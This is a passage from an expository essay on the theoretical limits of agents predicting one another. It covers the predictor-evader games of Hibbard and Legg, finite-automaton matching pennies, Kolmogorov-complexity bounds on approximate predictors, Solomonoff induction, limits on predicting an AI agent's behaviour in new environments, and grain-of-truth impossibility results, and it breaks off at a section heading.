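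A predictor can also prove what B will answer without running it. For example, B might spend a trillion steps on a calculation and then answer yes whatever the result, and anyone can prove this by reading the last line of its program. In harder cases, searching for a proof could take longer than running B. Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, so B's builder could make B easy to predict by publishing a proof along with the code.

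No shortcut works for every agent, because the time hierarchy theorem rules out one that is always right about D. A predictor without enough time can still estimate. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements of arithmetic, including statements about what long computations will output, and refines them over time. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies forecasters that learn about computations that take too much computation to run by observing smaller ones. It shows that reliable learning is impossible in general, but also gives algorithms whose predictions converge to the best possible ones under further conditions.

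### Predicting every opponent within a time limit

A predictor with enough time doesn't need the other agent's source code. In Hibbard's game, some predictor eventually predicts every evader that works within a given time limit, and some evader eventually evades every predictor that works within the same limit. The limit f(n), the number of steps allowed before the nth choice, can be any computable, steadily increasing function.

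The predictor is a version of Legg's short predictor for fast agents. After n rounds, it runs every program of up to n bits for f(n + 1) steps and follows the first one whose choices match the evader's so far. It also gives each program the predictor's past choices as input, because an evader can react to them. Hibbard builds the evader by reversing the choices of the predictor's program.

The proof relies on giving the predictor far more time than the evader. The predictor runs about 2^(n+1) programs, each for up to f(n + 1) steps. If the limit is n², an evader may take about 10,000 steps before its 101st choice, while the predictor may take more than 10^34. A predictor and an evader with these powers can't both keep to the limit, because if they played each other, each would eventually win every round, which is impossible.

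Hibbard also considers Legg's limit, 2^n. After about 400 rounds, it exceeds the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of 10^120 for the number of elementary operations the universe has performed in its history. The predictor for this limit could therefore in principle learn any sequence that anything in the universe can generate, but it would be too slow to run.

An agent that tosses a fair coin before every choice wins half the rounds against any opponent. A pseudorandom generator gives no such guarantee, because an opponent with enough computing time will eventually reproduce its output. *Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) applies this to physics experiments in which Alice and Bob use algorithms to choose the inputs to their devices. An eavesdropper who prepares the devices needs to know only an upper limit on the algorithms' running time, even one as high as 2^(2^n) steps.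 The devices can then predict the inputs from some point on and simulate correlations stronger than quantum mechanics allows.

Hibbard tested whether computing power also decides the game between simple agents, using programs that learn an opponent's habits with lookup tables. The programs usually began with tables of equal size, and a program's table grew when it won rounds and shrank when it lost them. For a wide range of settings, one side ended up with all the memory and kept it. More frequent random choices prevented this. These experiments are weaker evidence for an arms race than the theorem is, because their rules reward each win with more memory, which makes a small lead likely to grow.

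Hibbard's predictor needs far more time than its opponents. Even among predictors with the same time limit, there isn't always one that does as well as all the others. Say that one predictor dominates another if the probability it gives to an agent's first n actions is always at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives. Consider the predictors that take at most a constant multiple of 2^n steps to predict the nth action, where each predictor can have its own constant. If good enough pseudorandom generators exist, none of these predictors dominates all the others.

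For example, an agent's nth answer might be the output of a pseudorandom generator that takes g(n) · 2^n steps to compute, where g(n) is the number of times 2 divides n. Anyone who uses fewer steps can only guess. A predictor limited to 2 · 2^n steps has to guess the 8th answer, the 24th, the 40th and so on, because 2 divides each of these numbers three times. A rival that uses 3 · 2^n steps gets them right. On each of these answers, which are one in sixteen, the rival gives the correct answer twice as much probability as the predictor does, so after 1,600 answers it has given the correct sequence 2^100 times as much. The same argument works for a predictor limited to any other constant times 2^n steps.

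A predictor with enough additional time can dominate this whole class. It runs a slowly growing list of the class's predictors and takes a weighted average of their probabilities.

### Games between finite automata

To run B, A also needs enough memory to hold B's working state at every step. Bun notes that simulation needs only a constant factor more memory, so the hierarchy theorem for memory has no logarithmic factor. Two agents can't both run each other to the end within the same memory limit, since each would need more memory than the other. But A can reuse its memory, so it can run a thousand agents one after another in the space that the largest one needs, although their running times add up.

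Game theorists have measured the value of extra memory with finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's move, and that state and the opponent's move determine the next state. A machine with k states has log₂ k bits of working memory. In a repeated zero-sum game, each player chooses an automaton in advance, possibly at random, and receives its average payoff per round.

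A polynomially larger automaton has hardly any advantage over an unknown opponent. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) proves that as both automata grow, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, even if the size of one is a polynomial in the size of the other. In matching pennies, a player with k^100 states can therefore win little more than half the rounds against an opponent with k states when k is large.

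The advantage appears when the larger automaton has exponentially many states. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, find the size at which it plays almost as if it knew each of the opponent's moves in advance. Neyman, in *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, calls this effective prediction: whatever the payoffs are, the larger automaton can, with high probability, give a best reply in most rounds. If the players have |I| and |J| possible moves, the threshold against a k-state opponent is near

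min(|I|, |J|)^k.

The number of states the larger automaton needs is exponential in k, the number of states in the smaller one. For matching pennies, it is near 2^k. With more than 2.001^k states, the larger automaton's share of rounds won approaches 100% as k grows. With 1.999^k states, it still wins nearly all rounds, so there is no sudden jump at 2^k, but the opponent keeps winning a small share however large k becomes.

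The larger automaton works by trial and error. It plays a random sequence of slightly more than k moves, during which an opponent with k states must return to an earlier state. The automaton guesses when this happens, and if it has won almost every round between the two visits to that state, it repeats those moves forever, so the opponent keeps cycling through the same states and losing. Otherwise, the automaton tries another random sequence. In matching pennies, k random moves match the opponent's with probability 2^(−k), so the automaton needs on the order of 2^k sequences, or slightly fewer if it tolerates a few losses.

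An exponential number of states requires only linear memory, since a machine with 2^k states has k bits of working memory. The larger automaton starts without the opponent's code, so it has to learn the opponent's moves during play. Recording a cycle of k heads-or-tails moves takes k bits.

### A ten-state opponent

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, makes the comparison with a known opponent more exact by studying how many states a matcher needs to win all but finitely many rounds of matching pennies.

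If the matcher knows the code of a k-state opponent, it needs only k states. For a ten-state opponent, the matcher copies the ten states and keeps only the transitions that the opponent makes after a loss. The copy then passes through the same states as the opponent and shows the same side of the coin every time. Because the opponent never wins, the matcher doesn't need the transitions that follow a win.

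If the matcher knows only that the opponent has ten states, it needs at least 990 states itself. Makarov considers opponents that cycle through all ten states for as long as they keep losing. The moves in each cycle form a ring of ten binary digits, and there are 99 such rings that don't repeat a shorter pattern. To beat an opponent forever, the matcher must end up in a cycle that plays the same ring. Different rings need separate cycles, each with at least ten states, which gives 99 × 10 = 990. For an opponent with n states, the same count gives a lower bound of approximately 2^n when n is large.

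Makarov also proves that 2^n states times a polynomial in n are enough. Working through the construction for n = 10 gives about 750 million states. Ben-Porath's earlier method tests every possible opponent in turn and needs about 10^25 states. Makarov's construction needs far fewer because the matcher has to identify only how the opponent behaves while the opponent is losing. There are about 10^24 descriptions of a ten-state automaton, so specifying one takes about 80 bits. But an opponent that uses ten states while it loses can follow at most 20,480 patterns, so specifying its pattern takes fewer than 15 bits.

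| What the matcher knows about a ten-state opponent | States it needs |
|---|---|
| The complete code | 10 are enough |
| Everything except the starting state | 100 are enough |
| Only that it goes round ten states in a circle while it loses | At least 990 |
| Only that it has ten states | At least 990, and about 750 million are enough |

The predictor may not need any extra states when it doesn't know the opponent's starting state, since Makarov's calculations for automata with up to four states suggest that n states are still enough. It needs extra states mainly because it doesn't know which moves the opponent makes in its ten states.

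Learning those moves also takes time. According to Neyman and Spencer, a large enough automaton can outguess a k-state opponent if the game lasts much longer than k log k rounds (about 10,000 for k = 1,000). Neyman has conjectured that in much shorter games even unlimited memory gives almost no advantage. This would fit the number of bits involved, since describing a k-state automaton takes on the order of k log k bits and each of its moves in matching pennies reveals at most one bit. A matcher that starts with the opponent's code can win from the first round.

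## How well can a model simpler than the agent predict it?

A predictor that is never wrong about B must contain all the information in B's behaviour, but one that may sometimes be wrong can be smaller, by an amount that depends on the agent. To predict the coin-toss agent correctly 90 percent of the time, a model needs more than half as many bits as the agent. If an agent mostly follows a rule, a tiny model can be right more than 90 percent of the time.

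### What an error saves

From here on, K(B) is the complexity of B's behaviour over N yes-or-no situations, which we can write as a table of N bits. Let P be a model that is wrong in at most a fraction δ of the situations, where δ is at most one half. (If a model is wrong more often, we can reverse its answers.) Anyone who has P and a list of its mistakes can reconstruct B's table by running P in every situation and reversing the answers on the list. There are at most 2^(N·H(δ)) possible lists, where

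H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ))

is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1/2. Specifying the list therefore takes at most N·H(δ) bits, plus a term of order log N to record N and the number of mistakes. P and the list together describe B, so

K(P) ≥ K(B) − N·H(δ) − O(log N).

With δ = 0 this is the bound for perfect predictors again, up to the logarithmic term. For the coin-toss agent with 1,000 situations, and ignoring that term, the bound gives the following sizes:

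| Share of situations the model may get wrong | Minimum size in bits | Size of a model that stores some answers and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 919 | 980 |
| 10% | 531 | 800 |
| 25% | 189 | 500 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last column describes the obvious way to save memory, which is to store some answers and guess the rest. A model that stores 800 answers and guesses the other 200 gets about 100 wrong, so it needs 800 bits for an error rate of 10 percent.

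A model can do better by spreading its errors out. Suppose it divides the situations into groups of three, stores each group's majority answer, and predicts that answer for all three situations. Two of the eight possible patterns are unanimous and cause no errors, and the other six cause one each. The model is wrong 25 percent of the time on average and needs about 333 bits instead of 500.

Rate-distortion theory, which studies how far we can compress data if we accept some errors, shows that larger groups bring the size close to the minimum. For an error rate of 10 percent, imagine a long list of tables chosen at random. One random table differs from B's in at most 100 places with a probability of about 2^(−535). If the list has about 2^545 tables, the expected number of possible tables that are not this close to any entry is below one, so some list of this length has a close entry for every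 table. A program can find the first such list by brute force, given only the numbers 1,000 and 100 and the length of the list. B's model is then a close entry's position in the list, which takes about 545 bits. (The search would take absurdly long, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores time.)

An agent with 1,500 bits of memory can't store both its own 1,000-bit code and that of an independent agent of the same size. But if the other agent is the coin-toss agent, the 500 spare bits are enough, apart from the logarithmic overhead, for a model that predicts its behavior correctly in about 89 percent of situations.

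But the entropy bound is not always attainable. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, shows that some strings are much harder to approximate than their complexity suggests. In one of its examples, scaled to a million situations, the agent has a complexity of about 732,000 bits. A model that is wrong in one sixth of the situations needs about 82,000 bits, exactly what the bound requires. Below about 82,000 bits, the lowest achievable error rate jumps to one third, although the bound at that error rate is zero bits.

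### Missing bits reappear as log loss

Instead of a plain yes or no, a model can give a probability. Its log loss is the sum of log₂(1/p) over all situations, where p is the probability it gave to B's actual answer. An answer with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and an answer with probability 1/8 adds three. The bound then takes a simpler form:

K(B) ≤ K(P) + log loss + O(1).

To prove it, we use P to encode B's table as a number between 0 and 1. P's probabilities for the first situation divide this interval into a part for yes and a part for no, each as long as its probability. We keep the part that belongs to B's answer, divide it in the same way for the second situation, and continue. If the total log loss is L, the final interval has length 2^(−L), and about L + 2 binary digits are enough to identify it. Anyone who has P can read these digits and retrace B's answers. (We count N as part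 of P.)

P's log loss is therefore at least the number of bits it lacks, up to a constant. If P holds 400 bits about the coin-toss agent, its log loss is at least about 600 bits, however it uses them. P would have a log loss of exactly 600 bits if it stored 400 answers and gave both possible answers probability 1/2 in each of the other 600 situations.

The same accounting applies to an ideal 531-bit model that is right 90 percent of the time. If it assigns each prediction a probability of 0.9, each of its 900 correct predictions adds about 0.15 bits to the log loss, and each of its 100 mistakes adds about 3.3 bits. The log loss is 469 bits, which brings the total with the model's own 531 bits to 1,000.

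Log loss also penalizes overconfidence, which the error rate does not measure. If the same model gave its predictions a probability of 0.99, its log loss would rise to 677 bits. If it gave them a probability of 1, its log loss would become infinite at the first mistake.

Most strings can't be compressed much, and *How Many Strings Are Easy to Predict?* (Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin, 2005) extends this result to prediction. Compared with always giving both answers probability 1/2, even an ideal predictor with unlimited time saves m bits or more on at most one table in 2^m. The paper proves a similar result for other penalties, including the squared difference between the prediction and the answer, with a different number in place of 2.

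### A rule with exceptions

Most agents that anyone would build are more regular than coin-toss tables. For example, an agent might follow a 100-bit rule in 9,500 of 10,000 situations and do the opposite in the other 500, which are scattered irregularly. There are about 2^2860 ways to choose the exceptions, so specifying them takes about 2,860 bits, and the agent's complexity is about 2,960 bits. The rule alone is about 3 percent of that length, but it predicts the agent correctly 95 percent of the time.

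If the agent had chosen its answers in all 10,000 situations by coin toss, a model would need at least 7,136 bits to be right 95 percent of the time. A small model's accuracy therefore depends on how the agent's complexity is distributed across situations as well as on the total. With a billion situations and the same share of exceptions, the agent's complexity would be about 286 million bits, and the 100-bit rule would still be right 95 percent of the time.

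A 100-bit model can predict the original agent correctly 95 percent of the time, but a model needs at least 2,150 bits to be right 99 percent of the time.

Kolmogorov proposed a curve that shows this trade-off for any string. In our setting, a model is a set S of tables that includes B's table. The structure function gives the size of the smallest such set that we can describe in α bits:

h(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains B's table and K(S) ≤ α }.

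For the agent with exceptions, S can be the set of all tables that break the rule in exactly 500 places. Describing S takes 100 bits for the rule and a few dozen for the numbers, and log₂|S| is about 2,860. Each bit added to the description can then halve the set, so h falls by one per bit until it reaches zero.

Grünwald and Vitányi separate a string's structure from its remaining randomness by using the simplest set that gives an optimal description of the string. Here the structure is the 100-bit rule, and the randomness is the 2,860 bits that specify the exceptions. The length of the rule is roughly the agent's sophistication, a measure Aaronson discusses.

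Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that the curve h(α) is also the lowest log loss that any predictor of complexity at most α can achieve, up to logarithmic terms. To turn a set S into a predictor, we take the tables in S that match B's answers so far and use the share of them whose next answer is yes as the probability of yes. Each answer multiplies the number of matching tables by the probability that the predictor gave it. The number falls from |S| to one, so the total log loss is log₂|S|. Conversely, if a predictor has a log loss of m bits on B's table, we can let S be the set of all tables on which its loss is at most m bits. This set has at most 2^m tables, because the probabilities of all tables add up to one.

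They also show that the curve can have almost any shape, provided that h(α) + α never increases. For example, some agent with 10,000 situations has a complexity of about 5,200 bits. A 5,000-bit model of it can do little better than store half the answers and guess the others, but another 200 bits make the model perfect. As with K itself, we can keep searching for better models, but in general no program can determine whether a much better one of the same size exists.

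Vereshchagin and Vitányi's paper on rate distortion describes an experiment in which an ordinary compression method separated a rule from noise. The data were a simple picture of a cross with random noise added. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. The best model at about 250 bits differed from the clean cross in only three places, and larger models began to reproduce the noise. A compressor only gives an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, so this success doesn't guarantee that the method works on other data.

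### Learning by watching

So far, the predictor has been given P. A predictor can also start with no information about B and learn from B's answers. Suppose the learner gives each computable behaviour Q the weight 2^(−K(Q)). These weights add up to at most 1, by the argument about non-overlapping intervals in Section 3. In each situation, the learner discards every behaviour that contradicts an answer B has already given. It then adds up the weights of the remaining behaviours that give each possible answer, and predicts the answer with the larger total.

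This learner makes at most K(B) mistakes, however many situations there are:

1. When the learner is wrong, the behaviours that share its wrong prediction have at least half of the remaining weight. The learner now discards them.
2. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2^(−m).
3. The learner never discards B's own behaviour, so the remaining weight is at least 2^(−K(B)).
4. So 2^(−K(B)) ≤ 2^(−m), which means that m ≤ K(B).

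If B follows a 100-bit rule in a million situations, the learner is wrong at most 100 times. The bound is useless for the coin-toss agent, because it allows about 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 situations, while blind guessing makes only about 500.

No deterministic learner can improve on this bound by much for every agent. For any such learner, there is an agent that does the opposite of what the learner predicts in the first m situations and answers no from then on. The learner is therefore wrong about this agent at least m times. A list of the first m answers is enough to describe the agent, so its complexity is at most about m + 2 log₂ m bits.

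The proof depends on the learner finding out what B did. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* considers a learner that finds out only whether its prediction was right. Suppose B always takes the same action out of a million possible ones. Specifying that action takes about 20 bits, but the learner may make 999,999 wrong predictions before finding it. This problem doesn't arise with only two possible actions, because the learner can infer the right one from a wrong prediction.

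A similar gap appears if the learner's actions affect what it observes. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* points out that an error may then eliminate less than half the weight. The paper proves only a limit on the order of 2^K mistakes, where K is the complexity of the environment, but conjectures a limit proportional to K.

### Solomonoff's bound

For the agent with exceptions, the mistake bound allows 2,960 errors, although the rule alone makes 500. A learner that works with probabilities comes much closer to the rule. It assigns weights 2^(−K(P)) to probabilistic models P and uses the weighted average of their probabilities. This average gives B's whole table at least 2^(−K(P)) times the probability that any single model P gives it. Taking logarithms, we get

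log loss of the learner ≤ K(P) + log loss of P

for every P in the average. One of these models follows the rule with 95 percent confidence. The learner's log loss therefore exceeds that model's by little more than 100 bits over all 10,000 situations.

Ray Solomonoff studied a learner of this kind that averages over all computable models. If B is deterministic, the learner's predictions soon become nearly certain. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the probabilities the learner gives to wrong answers add up to at most K(B)·ln 2, however many situations it faces. For an agent with a 100-bit rule, the total is at most about 69.

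Solomonoff's more general result covers agents that choose at random. Suppose B draws its answers from a computable probability distribution μ. Let pₜ be the true probability that B says yes in situation t, given its earlier answers, and let qₜ be the learner's estimate. Then

the sum over all t of the expected value of (pₜ − qₜ)² is at most K(μ)·ln 2/2.

The proof sets P = μ in the inequality for log loss. On average, the learner's log loss then exceeds that of a predictor who knows the true probabilities by at most K(μ) bits. By Pinsker's inequality, each situation adds at least (2/ln 2)(pₜ − qₜ)² bits to the expected difference in log loss. If μ has a complexity of 100 bits, the expected sum of the squared errors (pₜ − qₜ)² is therefore at most about 35. This means the learner's estimate can be off by 0.1 or more in at most about 3,500 situations on average, however many situations there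 are.

This doesn't make the agent's random choices predictable. If B tosses a fair coin each time, the learner soon estimates the probability correctly but still guesses wrong half the time. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore compares the learner's mistakes with those of a predictor that knows μ. If the informed predictor makes only finitely many mistakes, so does the learner. Otherwise, for a version of the learner that outputs definite predictions, the number of extra mistakes grows at most like the square root of the number the informed predictor has made.

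Neither of these universal learners can be a program. If the learner with the mistake bound were a program, Legg's recipe would produce an evader, also a program, that the learner mispredicts in every situation. This contradicts the bound, because the learner makes at most K(B) mistakes about any program B, and K(B) is finite. The same argument works for Solomonoff's learner, which would have to give the evader's answers a probability of at most 1/2 forever.

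A learner that considers fewer agents can be computable. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* generalizes Solomonoff's method to other classes of models and other weights, with similar bounds on the errors. For example, a learner that knows B is one of 1,000 particular programs, all of which always answer, can give them equal weights. It then makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining programs, and ten halvings would leave less than one. These guarantees require the class to contain B or a model close to it, which is hard to ensure for two learners that model each other.

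### Where the learned bits go

A learner's program can be very short, but the bound for perfect predictors applies to the program and its data together, as it does for the interpreter that needs B's code. If the coin-toss agent will face all its situations a second time, a learner must store about 1,000 bits to predict every action correctly that time.

A learner may get the bits it needs quickly. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives an example in which the first observation contains about six million bits of information and determines all the later ones. Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors in this case, but the paper proves that the learner makes only a bounded number after the first observation, because it can then describe the rest in few bits. In general, future errors depend on how many bits the learner still lacks given what it has seen,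 and a learner that starts with B's source code lacks almost none.

A learner with too little memory has to choose what to keep. For the agent with exceptions, it could keep the 100-bit rule and forget the exceptions, but it would then be wrong 5 percent of the time.

### One situation can matter more than the average

A model with a low error rate may still be worthless if it errs where the stakes are high. Suppose B follows a simple rule in 9,999 of 10,000 situations and breaks it in one. A model that contains only the rule is right 99.99 percent of the time. Specifying the exception takes about 13 bits, so a model chosen for its small size and low average error may well leave it out. The model will then fail in that situation, even if a large sum of money depends on the prediction.

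A can also use a simpler model of B when only a few situations matter. If A knows in advance that only ten situations matter, and B makes a yes-or-no choice in each, ten bits are enough to record those choices, even if B's behavior elsewhere is extremely complex. A could also weight mistakes by how much harm they do instead of counting them all equally. But A has to know how harmful each mistake would be before it decides what to leave out of the model.

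Mistake bounds have the same weakness, because they limit how many errors a learner makes but not when it makes them. A learner that makes at most 100 mistakes could make the last of them in the millionth situation. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a bound for individual situations. If B is deterministic, the probability that Solomonoff's learner gives to the wrong answer in situation n is at most a constant times

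2^(2k − K(n)),

where k is roughly the complexity of B's first n answers. If k is 10 and n takes 40 bits to describe, this is about one in a million, times the constant. But if n is a round number with a short description, such as 2^40, the bound tells us nothing.

B might follow a rule until situation n and then do the opposite. A program for this needs only about K(n) more bits than the rule. When n is easy to describe, such an agent is almost as simple as one that always follows the rule, so even an ideal learner has to take the possibility seriously.

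### Behaviour in new situations

B's past behaviour doesn't determine what B will do in a new kind of situation, even if the observer has unlimited data. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can still infer if the agent pursues a known goal competently.

The agent is an AI system that chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own causal model of the world. The model specifies how each variable depends on others and on hidden random factors, so it also implies what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a certain value. Utility lies between 0 and 1.

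Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who knows the probability of every outcome after each decision in the training environment, but doesn't know the mechanisms that produce the outcomes or the agent's model. They assume that the agent is grounded, which means that its model gives the correct probabilities for each decision in that environment. The environment then changes, for example through an intervention that sets a variable Z to the value z. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision after the change, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

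Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability under such an intervention. It becomes simple if the agent has no further information when it decides and the outcome is either success or failure. The observer can then rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P(z and success, after d) + P(z and failure, after d*) > 1,

where both probabilities come from the training environment. The data don't show what would have happened under z in cases where Z had another value. In the worst case for d, it would have failed in all of them and d* would have succeeded. The observer can rule out d* only if d is still better under this assumption.

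Neither probability can exceed the probability of z. So if Z had the value z in at most half of the training cases, whatever the decision, the observer can't rule anything out.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call 0 and 1. In training, 40 percent of patients had a certain blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that gives everyone this blood pressure. Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, but two world models fit all the data equally well:

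| World model | Success of treatment 0 with the second drug | Success of treatment 1 with the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model chooses treatment 1, and an agent with the second chooses treatment 0. The models differ on the patients who would otherwise have had a different blood pressure, and the training data contain no information about how those patients respond to the drug.

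Before seeing any data, the observer knows only that the agent's expected advantage from treatment 1 lies between −1 and 1. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the data narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. The range still includes both positive and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Extra memory wouldn't help the observer here, because both world models are tiny, with only five equally likely hidden cases. A learner that prefers simple models would favour the one with the shorter description, but the agent may use the other.

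The bounds become tighter if the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has intervened on some of the variables. Knowing part of the causal structure can tighten them too. If the observer and the agent know only that some mechanism will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data. Information about the new environment can restore some predictability. In one version of the example, the AI moves to older patients, and the share with the relevant blood pressure rises from 40 to 90 percent. The bounds Bellot and colleagues derive for this case are still too wide to rule out either treatment, but they note that tighter bounds are possible.

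The assumptions about the agent are strong, and weaker ones widen the range. If the probabilities in the agent's model may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in a standard measure of distance, the advantage of treatment 1 lies between about −0.55 and 0.88. The agent might also pursue a goal that only resembles the one the observer measures. If the agent counts each measured success as a success with a probability of at least 0.9, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. Without any assumption about how the two goals are related, the observer learns nothing about the agent's choice.

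An observer with the agent's source code would not face this uncertainty if the code contains the world model in a usable form. The observer could set the blood pressure in that model and see which of the two treatments the agent prefers. That takes computing time, but no further data about the agent's past behaviour.

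## Can two probabilistic predictors both be right about each other?

Two agents can both be right about each other if they predict probabilities instead of definite actions. This works even in matching pennies, where exact predictions led to a contradiction. Learning such forecasts by watching each other is harder, and the known general solution relies on a device that no program can compute.

### Evading a predictor that tosses coins

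Legg points out that choosing guesses at random "does not fundamentally avoid the problem" a predictor faces against an evader. The evader can't foresee the coin tosses, but it can run the predictor's program to estimate how likely each guess is, and then give the less likely answer. The predictor is therefore right at most about half the time, which is no better than blind guessing.

A predictor that gives probabilities has the same problem. If it assigns yes a probability of 0.7, the evader answers no. The true answer never gets a probability appreciably above 1/2, so the log loss is at least about one bit per answer. The predictor can keep the loss at exactly one bit by always assigning 1/2, but this forecast is wrong about the evader. An evader that answers yes whenever the two probabilities are equal will then answer yes every time. If the predictor raises its probability of yes, the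 evader switches to no.

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Legg cites the statistician Philip Dawid's observation that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences.

### A pair of forecasts that are both right

In matching pennies, let m and e now be the probabilities with which the matcher and the evader play heads. The matcher does best to always play heads if e is above 1/2 and always play tails if e is below 1/2. The evader's best replies to m are the reverse.

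Suppose both players know these probabilities and respond as well as they can. If e were above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads, so the evader would always play tails, and e would be 0. If e were below 1/2, the matcher would always play tails, so the evader would always play heads, and e would be 1. So e must be 1/2, and by the same reasoning m must be 1/2. Each player can then correctly forecast that the other will play heads with probability 1/2, but neither can use that forecast to win more often.

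The equation P = f(P) from the discussion of evaders shows why probabilities help. P is the prediction, and f(P) is the agent's response. If P must be 0 or 1, the equation has no solution for an agent that defies predictions. If P can be any probability and f is continuous, there is always a solution. The graph of f starts at or above the diagonal at P = 0 and ends at or below it at P = 1, so it must meet the diagonal. For example, if the agent says yes with probability 1 − P, the solution is P = 1/2.

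The f of Legg's evader is not continuous. The evader outputs yes with certainty if P is at most 1/2 and no with certainty otherwise, so the graph of f jumps over the diagonal. The best replies in matching pennies jump at the same point. But a player who faces a probability of exactly 1/2 does equally well with either side, so any probability is a best reply there, which fills the gap. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to games with any finite number of players and moves, and is one standard way to prove that every such game has a Nash equilibrium.

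A probabilistic predictor can therefore be right about an agent that is willing to randomize when it is indifferent. But if the agent's builder cares only about proving the predictor wrong, any forecast the agent is told will still be incorrect.

A forecast of 1/2 gives no information about the next move, but other correct forecasts can be informative without being exploitable. Suppose a match on heads pays the matcher 2 instead of 1, and everything else stays the same. The matcher is then indifferent when 2e = 1 − e, which gives e = 1/3, while the evader is still indifferent at m = 1/2. Knowing that the evader will play tails two thirds of the time lowers the matcher's log loss from 1 bit to about 0.92 bits per round. The matcher still can't use this to win more, because heads and tails both pay 2/3 on average.

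### The grain of truth

If the two players don't start with correct forecasts, they have to learn from each other's moves. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of strategies its opponent might follow and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities after every round and plays the best reply to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that play in an infinitely repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if each agent's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others really follow, a condition they called a grain of truth.

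Both agents can be right only if each one's list of possible opponent strategies includes the strategy the other actually uses. This is difficult because each agent's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other, and so on its own list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which this works. Two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The list contains only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. One of these strategies never defects first.

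An agent with this list estimates when its opponent will start defecting. Its best reply is to cooperate until that time seems close enough, and then defect for good. That strategy is on the list whatever the prior, so each agent has a grain of truth, and either both cooperate forever or both end up defecting. But if we add tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, some best replies are no longer on the list.

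In matching pennies, a Bayesian matcher that tries to cover every case by listing all computable opponents can't be a program. If it were, its list would include an evader that defeats it. Solomonoff's learner can't be a program for the same reason. An evader that lists all computable matchers can't be a program either, so neither player appears on the other's list.

We could add these more powerful agents to the list, but an agent that considers the longer list would usually have to be even more powerful. We can't list every strategy, computable or not, because there are uncountably many, and no prior can give each a positive probability.

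### Two impossibility results

Several theorems suggest that the problem has no satisfactory solution. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) considers players whose beliefs are diverse in a sense it calls neutrality. In many infinitely repeated games, if such players choose their best strategies, each picks one that its opponent was certain it would not play. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) proves a later version of the result, that in a large class of games no beliefs can satisfy learnability, consistency and a diversity condition together.

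A Bayesian player always has a best reply that doesn't randomize. Suppose both players in matching pennies use such replies and learn to predict each other. Then m = e and e = 1 − m must both hold, which is the same contradiction as before because each move is either 0 or 1. At least one player must therefore fail to learn, which means that its list of hypotheses left out what the other actually does.

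This reasoning would not apply if the players randomized, so the theorem needs a condition that limits how much randomizing can help. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) call this condition purity in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. For every random strategy on the list, the list must also include a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the random one plays with more than some fixed probability. For example, a list that includes "toss a fair coin every round" would meet this condition for that strategy if it also included "always heads".

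Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, challenge the assumption that players will randomize at all. They add a small random amount to each payoff, so each player is slightly unsure what game the other is playing. Suppose the matcher earns 1.003 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails. It is indifferent only if it believes the evader will play heads with probability 1/2.003, or about 0.49925. If its belief is off by even one part in a billion, one side is strictly better and the matcher plays it with certainty. When the random amounts come from a continuous distribution, the probability that a player's beliefs exactly equal the value needed for indifference is zero.

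The players therefore don't randomize, and their predictions can't all be right. If one player learns a pattern in the other's moves, it changes its behavior to exploit it. The other notices and adapts, which makes the first player's prediction wrong. Foster and Young show that this feedback makes the predicted probability of some action differ substantially from the true one in a positive fraction of rounds. They conclude that in some situations perfectly rational agents can't learn to predict each other from observed actions alone.

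That last restriction matters for agents with source code, because two programs that can read each other's payoffs and beliefs don't have to infer them from past moves. They would still need a reason to randomize in the right proportions when neither gains by it, and Foster and Young's argument shows how fragile such randomizing is.

### An oracle that is allowed to randomize

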